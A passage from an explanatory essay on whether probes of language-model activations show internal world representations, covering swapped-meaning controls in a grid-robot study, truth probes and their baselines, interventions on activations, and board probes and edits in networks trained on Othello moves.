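If the activations contain only the starting grid and a list of commands, the probe must learn a rule for each command and apply the rules in order. The word "turnRight" fits one rule as well as another, so a probe should be able to learn any of the three sets of meanings about equally well. If the activations contain the robot's actual position, the original probe can read it directly, while the others must convert it into the position the robot would have reached under the swapped meanings.

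In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst searching a pile of data for the robot's movements. The data may contain only the instructions, and a clever analyst could work out the movements from those without help from the model. Such an analyst should do equally well in what Jin calls a "Bizarro World", where the instructions mean something else.

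These are the scores for the robot's current state at the end of training:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All three probes did best with the original meanings. The flip comparison also showed that high probe scores alone can be misleading. Early in training, probe scores were high although the model's output was nonsense. At one point it answered every task with nine pickMarker commands, and a probe can easily learn what a handful of programs do. The flip probes did about as well at that stage. They scored lower only later, as the model learned to write correct programs.

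### A mirror, extra turns and a visible answer

The flip gaps are small, at 5.9, 2.3 and 1.7 points, but large gaps would be surprising even if the model tracked the robot perfectly. Without obstacles, the flipped path is a mirror image of the real one, as in the example above, so a probe that can read the real position only has to reflect it to get the flipped one. The flip test therefore doesn't separate the two explanations well.

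The adversarial gaps are larger, at 10.1, 12.4 and 6.2 points, but the adversarial task may be harder. Under the original meanings, two of the five commands turn the robot and the two marker commands leave it where it is. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five turn it, so a probe working from a list of commands would have more to track. The adversarial gap was also erratic and often negative during the babbling phase, when the model had hardly learned anything that could favour either set of meanings, which is another reason to doubt that the tasks are equally hard.

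The prompt also included the finishing grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. Even a plain record of the text would contain this clue, which helps the original probe more than the others.

Jin and Rinard partly tested this by replacing the finishing grids with empty ones and having the model process the reference programs instead of writing its own. The table compares the gaps for the robot's state one command earlier, because the model can't determine which command comes next without the finishing grids.

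| Probe | Flip gap, answer visible | Flip gap, answer hidden | Adversarial gap, answer visible | Adversarial gap, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.5 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| One hidden layer | 1.9 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The flip gap almost disappears, so the visible answer may have caused much of it. The adversarial gap remains, but this could still be because the adversarial task is harder.

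The results for position suggest that the model worked out where the robot was instead of remembering it from the finishing grid of a similar program. Every training program had at least six commands, so the model was never trained on a finishing grid after five or fewer. Memory could help only from the sixth command, but the probe with two hidden layers was no more accurate there. It got the robot's position right 74.9 per cent of the time after five commands and 73.6 per cent after six. The linear probe's accuracy for direction did jump, from 51.5 to 59.9 per cent, which suggests that the model also remembered some results.

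### A fairer swap

In a follow-up paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard pointed out the problems with the visible answer and the harder task. They repeated the experiment with random programs and replaced the finishing grid with a copy of the starting grid. This time they swapped only the commands that move or turn the robot, so turnRight turned it left, turnLeft moved it forward and move turned it right. The marker commands kept their meanings.

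The new task is exactly as hard as the old one, both for a model trained on it and for that model's probe. All five commands are equally likely in a random program, so swapping these three only exchanges their names. If the activations recorded only the commands, the gap should be close to zero.

The gap was positive for all three probes by the end of training. The approximate scores for the two more powerful probes were:

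| States the probe had to read | Probe | Original score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 commands | One hidden layer | 48 | 12 |
| After 6–10 commands | Two hidden layers | 51 | 15 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands | One hidden layer | 52 | 4 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands | Two hidden layers | 58 | 7 |

The finishing grids in the training texts show states after six to ten commands, but never after fewer or more. The probes scored higher on the states that training never showed, but the gaps for those states were less than half as large. Someone looking only at the original scores would wrongly conclude that the model contributed more on those states.

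Swapping only move and turnLeft gave nearly the same gaps. Swapping only turnLeft and turnRight gave gaps that varied around zero, which Jin and Rinard again attribute to the mirror image. They argue that one positive result is enough to accept the hypothesis and that a negative one does not count against it. This is risky as a general rule, because someone who tries enough swaps may eventually find a gap by chance. But here two of the three swaps gave clear and similar gaps, and the mirror image is a good explanation for the third.

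This is strong evidence that the activations hold more than a record of symbols, but it doesn't show that they contain the robot's exact state. A running total of right turns minus left turns, for example, would favour the original meanings without giving a position. The swapped probes still scored about 36 after six to ten commands. Some of that would come from guessing, and some may come from a record of the commands stored alongside whatever the model had computed.

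Meaning here is the state of a situation, in a closed world where five rules define everything that can happen. The experiment doesn't test reference, since the robot exists only as a token in a grid. It also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because the starting and finishing grids work like the unit tests that they accepted as a partial source of meaning. But they thought a learner would need a built-in ability to interpret such tests, and this model learned to use them through next-token prediction alone.

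These experiments didn't involve editing the model's activations, so they can't show whether the model used its representation of the grid when writing programs. Rinard told MIT News that this remains an open question.

### Real code and ordinary language

Researchers do not seem to have applied swapped-meaning probing to natural language or to large general-purpose models. Jin and Rinard explain that this is difficult because the researcher has to know what people would have written if the words had meant something else. In the grid world, a program can generate that text. For Maria's story, someone would have to decide what English would look like if "in" meant "under", and then show that the changed language was no harder to follow. Some labels have no sensible alternative. Jin and Rinard ask, for example, what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

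*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied a related control, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's random labels, to two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict success from activations, but they could do this just by recognising positions in the text where success is common. The control therefore shuffles the labels among cases at the same position. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama and 0.26 on Qwen, so position can't be the whole explanation. The probes could still be working out the answer themselves from text stored in the activations.

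Other studies swap meanings but examine only a model's answers. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* reports that accuracy in predicting a program's final state reached 90 per cent under standard rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with swapped meanings and more complex programs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses similar swaps to test whether a model can predict if a program will stop with an error. In both studies, the model is given the new rules and has to follow them, so a failure may only mean that it couldn't set aside the usual meaning of a plus sign. Jin and Rinard swapped meanings only in the probe's labels, so their model was never given new rules to follow.

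*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on real code. The researchers probed Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 2 to 12 billion parameters for the job a variable does in a program, such as adding up values or keeping the best one found so far. Giving the variable a neutral name hardly affected the probes. The researchers also edited programs so that a variable no longer did its job. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 per cent for a predictor that used only the text of the code. But when the probes were used to give yes-or-no answers, they classified 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables as still having the old job.

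These edits change the text as well as the meaning, so a probe might succeed by using features of the text that the simpler predictor missed. Swapping the meanings avoids this problem because every symbol stays the same. Unlike the grid-world experiments, Vasson and colleagues also changed the activations while the models wrote code. This often changed what the variables did, but it frequently broke the program. When they counted only changes that left a program passing its tests, their chosen directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

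## Truth probes, and whether a model uses what a probe can read

"The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false because of where Denver is, and the sentence's grammar doesn't show this. Truth is therefore harder to probe for than part of speech. If one probe could separate true statements from false ones on many subjects, the activations would have to contain more than a record of the words. But a model could have this information in its activations and still not use it when it answers.

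### A direction for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that early truth probes built by Azaria and Mitchell failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that such probes might detect something that only correlates with truth in their training data. One possibility is close association between words. A probe that detects this would correctly accept "Paris is in France" but would also accept "Paris is not in France".

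Marks and Tegmark collected short statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and ran them through three Llama-2 models. Their simplest probe takes the average activations for true statements, μ⁺, and for false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

For a new statement, x is the statement's activations minus the overall average. The probe classifies the statement as true if θ · x is positive.

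In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. In the 13-billion model, however, the activations separated true from false in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", as one would expect if the activations mainly recorded whether the first number was bigger. In the 70-billion model, the two directions agreed.

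Negated statements are a good test because association and the word "not" can't be combined by addition. Let a be 1 if the two names are closely associated, and n be 1 if the statement contains "not".

| Statement | a | n | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | No |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | 0 | 1 | Yes |

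A linear probe that received only a and n would compute w₀ + w₁a + w₂n, which must be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Adding the two true rows gives 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0, and adding the two false rows gives 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ < 0. No weights can satisfy both inequalities, so if a linear probe gets all four kinds right, the network must already have computed how "not" changes the statement.

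Negation also helps separate truth from probable wording. In the 70-billion model, the probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.95 for the translations but at −0.89 for their negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would complete the sentence falsely. Probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on some of the sets where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

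### Different wording as a test

Garg set baselines for the place-name probes using only the names' spelling, and did the same for the truth probes using short sequences of letters and words from the statements. When trained and tested on the same set of statements, this text-only predictor did little better than guessing on most sets, but it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons.

A predictor can learn from the labels that "larger than" statements beginning with "ninety" are usually true and that those ending with it are usually false. By learning a weight for each number in each position, it can put the numbers in order without any prior information about them. A probe could learn the same weights from activations that record only the words, so its accuracy within these sets is almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

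None of those weights helps with "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". When Garg trained the text-only predictor on the number comparisons and tested it on the translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. A test on different wording is stronger evidence because a probe can pass only by using something the two sets have in common. This rules out shortcuts that work only on the training set's wording, including ones nobody has thought of.

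That common factor might still be probable wording rather than truth, since the correlation of 0.95 means that probable wording would also predict well which translations are true. Another of Garg's comparisons is more useful because its training statements included both cities and negated cities, and its test statements were negated translations, where improbable statements tend to be true. The text-only predictor scored 0.50, and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

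Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from being "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because all their statements were simple and uncontroversial. Separating these would require testing the model on popular misconceptions that it has enough information to reject.

### Reading the user's age and gender

Chen, Wu, DePodesta and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes' accuracies, 0.94 to 0.98, were about as high as those of the truth probes on new subjects. But Garg found that a classifier using only the text of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98, and the difference between each probe and the classifier was within the margin of error.

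The conversations were role-played, and their writers were supposed to reveal the attribute. The classifier could identify it from the user's side of the conversation alone. Its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained it on conversations with GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations with Llama-2-Chat. A probe that kept its accuracy in that test would be better evidence that the model represents the user. As Garg concludes, the original scores neither establish such a representation nor rule it out.

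### Removing what a probe reads

Even the best truth probe shows only that the information is there in a convenient form. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test whether a model needs it. Researchers first train a linear probe, whose weights form a vector w, and then remove from the activations h everything along that vector:

h′ = h − (w · h ÷ w · w) w

Now w · h′ is 0 for every text, so the probe can't tell one text from another. Other directions may carry the same information, so the researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing. Then they let the model continue from the altered activations. If removing the location of Maria's keys made the model as likely to answer "drawer" as "bag", the model probably needed that information.

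Removing anything may damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They found that how easily a property can be read from the activations need not match how important it is for the model's task. In the same year, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that models encode properties that their task does not require. This makes sense because the activations start from the words themselves, and training does little to remove harmless information.

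### Readable information without the expected effect

People who have lost money tend to take more risks while the loss is only on paper, and fewer once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, represents this distinction and bets accordingly. They computed the difference between the model's average activations for settled and unsettled outcomes, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. The resulting direction also distinguished settled from unsettled outcomes in new prompts, including some written by another model.

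The researchers then pushed the activations forward or backward along this direction while Gemma answered 648 prompts about betting and investing. Gemma could choose a stake between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the stake was zero at every strength they tried, and the average stake rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they pushed.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) summarises a similar result about logic from a September 2026 study by Sudheendra and Srivastava. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Probes could read validity almost perfectly from models' activations, even where the models' own judgements were close to guessing. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had weak effects, similar to those of pushing them in random directions.

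The mismatch can also go the other way. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple pictures. The network divides a picture into patches and has activations for each patch and for a summary token, from which it produces its answer. They copied activations from a run on one picture into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed.

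| Activations | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shapes, last layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | About 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, last layers | Yes | Yes |

In the most surprising result, shown in the first row, the researchers took a shape that appeared in two pictures, once beside another shape and once alone. When they copied its activations from the first picture into the second, the network answered "two" for the second picture. The copied activations seem to carry rough information about the total number of shapes, since with three or four shapes the copying raised the count but often failed to restore the correct number.

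The network may still use the summary token's early count, despite the result in the third row. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers keep writing to this token, which would overwrite the copied value. They tested 20 pairs of pictures, so the pattern is well supported for this network, but the network performs a much simpler task than a language model does.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports another mismatch across 32 language models. The researchers trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from each model, and tested whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs like "The keys to the drawer are missing" and "The keys to the drawer is missing". For all three kinds, how well the probe worked on a model did not significantly predict how well the model did on the pairs overall. The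 best predictor explained about 5 per cent of the variation between models.

On some of the harder pairs, the researchers checked whether the probe had found the crucial link, such as the one between "keys" and "are". The probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases. Their results did correlate on one type of grammar, pronouns such as "herself" that must agree with an earlier noun. But the researchers distrust that result, because a control probe trained to recover distances between fixed word vectors also showed a correlation on a grammar task.

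This is good evidence against ranking models by their probe scores, but weaker evidence about what information any one model uses, because Agarwal and colleagues did not change the activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews experiments that changed them. In one, researchers altered what BERT encoded about the boundaries of relative clauses, and its choice of singular or plural verbs changed as English grammar would predict.

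### A badly chosen direction

Someone who believes that a model uses the information can reply that a failed intervention pushed in the wrong direction. In experiments that support this reply, Marks and Tegmark pushed Llama-2's activations along their truth directions while the model labelled Spanish translations as true or false. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

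| Training statements | How the researchers found the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified the translations about as accurately as the differences of averages did. A researcher who tried only logistic regression on the cities might have concluded that the model made little use of truth. Part of the gap between the two methods' effects may come from the size of the push, because the scaling Marks and Tegmark chose can never make the logistic-regression push longer than the difference-of-averages push.

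Accuracy can't identify the right direction because a probe only has to put the examples in the right order. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. The scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.6N

both place every review that praises the service above every one that criticises it. The second gives 1 or 1.6 to the first group and 0 or 0.6 to the second. Both scores are perfectly accurate, but only s₂ changes when the food gets worse.

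Klein then trained many probes on two language models, using examples in which the target and an irrelevant feature agreed 90 per cent of the time. Klein edited only the irrelevant feature in new texts to measure how much each probe depended on it. The table covers probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe. A value of 1 would mean that the edit moved the probe's score as far as a real change in the target.

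| What the probe should read | What the edit changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, in a biography | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Opinion in a product review | Use of "I" or "my" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Opinion in a product review | Use of "not" and similar words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

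Most of the consistent shift disappeared when the target and the irrelevant feature were unrelated in the training examples. Klein edited texts rather than activations, so these results concern what a probe measures, not what the model uses. But they suggest that an intervention could go wrong because pushing along a "service" direction that is partly about food would change both service and food.

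Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a single truth probe can lead to different conclusions depending on which features are removed from the model's activations. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe's direction changed the model's "True" or "False" answer for 6.1 per cent of statements. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score on actual statements changed 17.6 per cent of answers.

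Removing features that ranked highly both for the probe and for the sensitivity of the model's answer changed 27 per cent of answers, the largest effect the researchers found. Removing random features changed 1 per cent. This difference is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose features they already expected to affect the answer. On statements not used to choose the features, removing those that ranked highly for both changed 12 per cent of answers, compared with 9 per cent for those that ranked highly only for the probe.

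The reply somewhat weakens the evidence from the betting experiment too. Walsh and Barkett also asked Gemma directly whether an outcome was settled. A strong push towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 per cent. If the direction barely affects Gemma's answers about what it is supposed to represent, we learn little from its failure to change the bets.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence that a model doesn't use some information if the same intervention would often fail even when the model does use it. Suppose, with invented percentages, that an intervention fails 97 per cent of the time when the model doesn't use the information. If a poor direction also fails 80 per cent of the time when the model does use it, a failure multiplies the odds of use by 0.82 (0.80 ÷ 0.97). If a better direction would fail only 10 per cent of the time when the model uses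 the information, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.10. Researchers could estimate the real percentages by trying their method on information that they know a model uses.

Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed intervention therefore shows only that the model's use of the information the probe reads is "not established" by that route. This doesn't justify assuming by default that the model uses it. Someone who blames every failure on the direction tested still has to find a direction that works, and an apparent success also needs checking.

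In Eftekharizadeh's own experiment, a sentence before each question claimed that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This raised the rate at which three models gave that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the expert's choice again when explaining their answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a linear method could recover the choice from the activations with an R² of 0.95. Removing the direction it found had a small effect on the explanation, but a larger one than removing a comparable random direction. Removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels for the expert's choice reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

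## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

An intervention is easiest to judge when researchers can work out in advance exactly how the output should change. They can do this with board games because the rules determine which moves are legal in every position. The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, the game on which Coelho Mollo and Millière base their suggestion that prediction alone may sometimes give internal states content.

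### Why a list of moves is not a board

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. Each square has a letter for its row and a number for its column. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4.

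The next table shows part of row C after two short games that differ only in Black's second move.

| Moves (Black starts) | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5, C4, D3, C6 | Empty | White | White | White |
| C5, C4, C3, C6 | Black | Black | Black | White |

Black places a disc on C5 in both games. In the first game, White's move to C6 traps that disc between C4 and C6, so it turns white. In the second, Black's move to C3 has already turned C4 black, so the disc on C5 stays black. The list of moves gives only squares, so one has to work out the flips to find the colour of C5.

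### Learning to make legal moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill was a token. The tokens started with random vectors, so the network began with no information that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. Its only training task was to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

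There are far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all. As a further check, the researchers trained another network without any game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent. The network can't have done this by recalling whole games, but it could have recalled shorter patterns, because the same lines of discs make moves legal in every part of the game.

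Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. A flexible probe might compute which discs flip itself, but the same kind of probe still got at least 25 per cent wrong on the untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. So most of the improvement probably came from what the network had learned.

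### Mine and theirs

The linear probes failed because of the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with 75 per cent when the labels were black and white.

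A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "theirs" and White is about to move. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour, for the same reason that no weighted sum of association and the word "not" gives the truth of a statement. A probe with a hidden layer can combine them, which explains why the first study's more flexible probes succeeded.

The relative labels suit the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues also found attention operations in the network that draw only on every second move, which are one player's moves. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board.

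### How much of the board follows from who placed each disc

Garg compared these probes with predictors that receive facts about the moves but never compute a flip. The table shows the share of squares each got right.

| Information used | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answers "empty") | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The square and the number of moves so far | 0.62 | 0.62 |
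| The same, plus the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Activations, read by a linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Activations, read by a more flexible probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Predicting each square's state from who placed a disc there is correct for the empty squares but for only about 65 per cent of the discs, because many have since flipped. The linear black/white probe scores below this baseline. Adding the network's activations to the placement data also didn't improve a linear predictor of black and white, so the score of 0.74 is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/theirs probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

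The flexible black/white probe recovers 45 per cent. This figure is probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. At the original study's accuracy of 98.3 per cent, the probe would recover roughly 90 per cent.

Garg correctly warns that a predictor with rough rules for guessing flips would raise the baseline accuracy, but such rules would have to get nearly every flip right to reach 99 per cent.

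### Changing the colour of one disc

The probes show that the board is decodable. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues edited the activations in five steps:

1. They chose a partial game and one square. After C5, C4, D3 and C6, for example, D5 is white and it is Black's turn.
2. They listed the legal moves on a board that differed from the real one only at that square.
3. They ran the network on the game as far as a middle layer. They then adjusted the activations for the latest move, a little at a time, towards a state in which the probe would read D5 as black.
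4. They repeated the adjustment after each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations and can restore the original colour.
5. They took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

For the example in the first step, changing D5 has these effects:

| Board | Legal moves for Black |
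|---|---|
| Real board | B4, B5, B6, D6, E3, F4, F5 |
| D5 changed to black | B3, B4, B5, B6, B7, E3, F3, F4, F5 |

If the edit works, the network should stop predicting D6 and start predicting B3, B7 and F3. An edit that only disrupted the network would be very unlikely to produce exactly these four changes.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They added a vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at the chosen square, using the same vector whatever the position. Both studies used sets of 1,000 test cases.

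| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour, gradual adjustment | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a colour, one added vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, one added vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, an illegal move included and a legal move left out, so an error rate of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per hundred boards. Neither method used the list of legal moves to choose the edit, so the researchers could not have tuned the edit to produce the result.

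The boards in the second row can't occur in any legal game, so they can't have appeared in the network's training data. Its success on them shows that it isn't looking up memorized games or whole boards. The edits also rule out the possibility that the probes read something that accompanies the board but doesn't affect the predictions. And they show the network predicting moves from a board that differs from the one in the actual game, much as the vervets climbed trees when there was no leopard.

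The edits don't rule out that the network relies on small patterns. A board that no game can reach still consists of ordinary rows and diagonals, and a network could handle it with a separate rule for each line of discs. The edits also don't show that the network always needs the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods work late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Edits to the board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits, so the network seems to use both methods.

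### A collection of local rules

A person following a game would update the board after each move. The network can't do this for a whole game, because it has eight layers and making up to 60 updates one after another would take about 60. Critics suggest that it instead relies on many rules that each cover a small part of the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in an early layer that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. It applies roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is often right, because a new disc on A4 may trap the discs next to it. But the move may have been legal only because of a line in another direction, and then a disc on B4 could still be "mine". Other parts of the network would have to correct the mistake.

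Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by training decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, to predict how strongly each neuron responds. The questions concern the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth of the eight layers, trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for over 70 per cent of the variation in the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

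The researchers then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, respond to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. They compared positions where the move was legal because of that pattern with positions where it was legal because of another. These are the results for the 48 squares away from the centre:

| Effect on the move's probability | Legal through the chosen pattern | Legal through another pattern |
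|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Fell below a tenth of its original value | 34% of positions | 8% of positions |
| Fell below a hundredth of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.8% of positions |

This is good evidence that the network contains local rules and uses them. But in about two-thirds of the positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the trees don't capture the whole mechanism.

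The finding is also a weaker objection to a world model than it first appears, because a network that represented the board perfectly could still need neurons of this kind. The trees receive the true board as input, and the neurons that fit them best are in the layers that turn the board into legal moves. The rules for that step are themselves local, since one suitable line of discs is enough to make a move legal.

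The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, which work out the board. The rule about A4 works most of the time, but nobody designing an Othello program would start from it. Simple rules don't fully explain even those layers, though, because Singh and colleagues cite work from 2025 on other circuits that carry flips from one move to the next and do not follow such rules. Many local rules can still add up to a world model if together they give the right board even in unusual positions.

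### Unusual positions and different training games

Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested this by applying the same-state tests from the taxi experiment to Othello. They compared the original network with a second one, which Li and colleagues had trained on games from human championships. The last column gives the share of games that stayed legal after the researchers replaced a tenth of the network's moves with the legal moves it gave the lowest probability.

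| Training games | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Games still legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1% |

The network trained on random games kept 97 per cent of its games legal even when half the moves were replaced. It did much better on this test than any of the taxi networks. If it relies on a patchwork of rules, those rules cover nearly the whole game.

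The championship network almost never gave the same continuations for two move sequences that led to the same board, although a probe could read the board from it with under 10 per cent of squares wrong. Its training may partly explain this poor result. Experts avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them will give those moves a low probability even if it represents the board correctly. This can lower recall, but it doesn't explain why the network began to make illegal moves after a few unexpected moves. The championship collection was also less than a hundredth of the size of the random one, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the number of games or their style made the difference.

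Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning Othello helps a network with other tasks that depend on the board. Their random-label test scored networks on treating two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, and one that had not learned it scored 0.71. They also trained networks to write out the whole board. One type, Mamba, often produced a board with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

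One explanation is that training penalises a wrong disc only when it changes which moves are legal. A probe can also score highly per square and still make a mistake on many boards. If errors were independent, a probe that got 99.6 per cent of squares right would get all 64 right only 77 per cent of the time. But these networks were not the one that the other studies edited, and their top moves were legal only about 90 per cent of the time, so their results are weak evidence about the original network. They do show that learning to predict Othello moves need not produce a board that a network can readily use for something else.

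### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each model twice, once from scratch and once starting from a version already trained on ordinary text. The table shows how often the versions trained from scratch made illegal moves, ordered from the best model to the worst.

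| Training games | Predicting one move | Predicting two moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 random games | 24–38% | 63–77% |
| 2 million random games | 8–16% | 26–36% |
| All the random games (about 20 million) | Under 0.1% | 3–6% |
| All the championship games | 4–6% | 22–28% |

The original result evidently doesn't depend on one design, but it does require a very large number of games. Training the models on ordinary text first usually made them worse at Othello. The two-move error rates are surprisingly high for the full set of random games. If both predictions were as reliable as a single one, fewer than 0.2 per cent of pairs would contain an illegal move. The models may be less reliable after their own moves, or the two-move test may have presented the task in an unfamiliar form.

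Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a mapping from one model's activations to another's. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy without giving the method any matched examples, and they consider this stronger evidence of a world model than probes provide. But the method compares the models with one another, not with the true board, so two models that had learned the same shortcuts would also match. The mine/theirs probes and the edits are better evidence of whether the activations contain the board.

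The paper also presents its results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn to connect symbols with things from symbols alone. Othello's symmetry counts against that interpretation. Rotating the board 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, so nothing in random games distinguishes the corner A1 from the opposite corner, H8. A learner could work out how all the squares are related and still be unable to point to A1 on a real board.

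### From Othello to ordinary text

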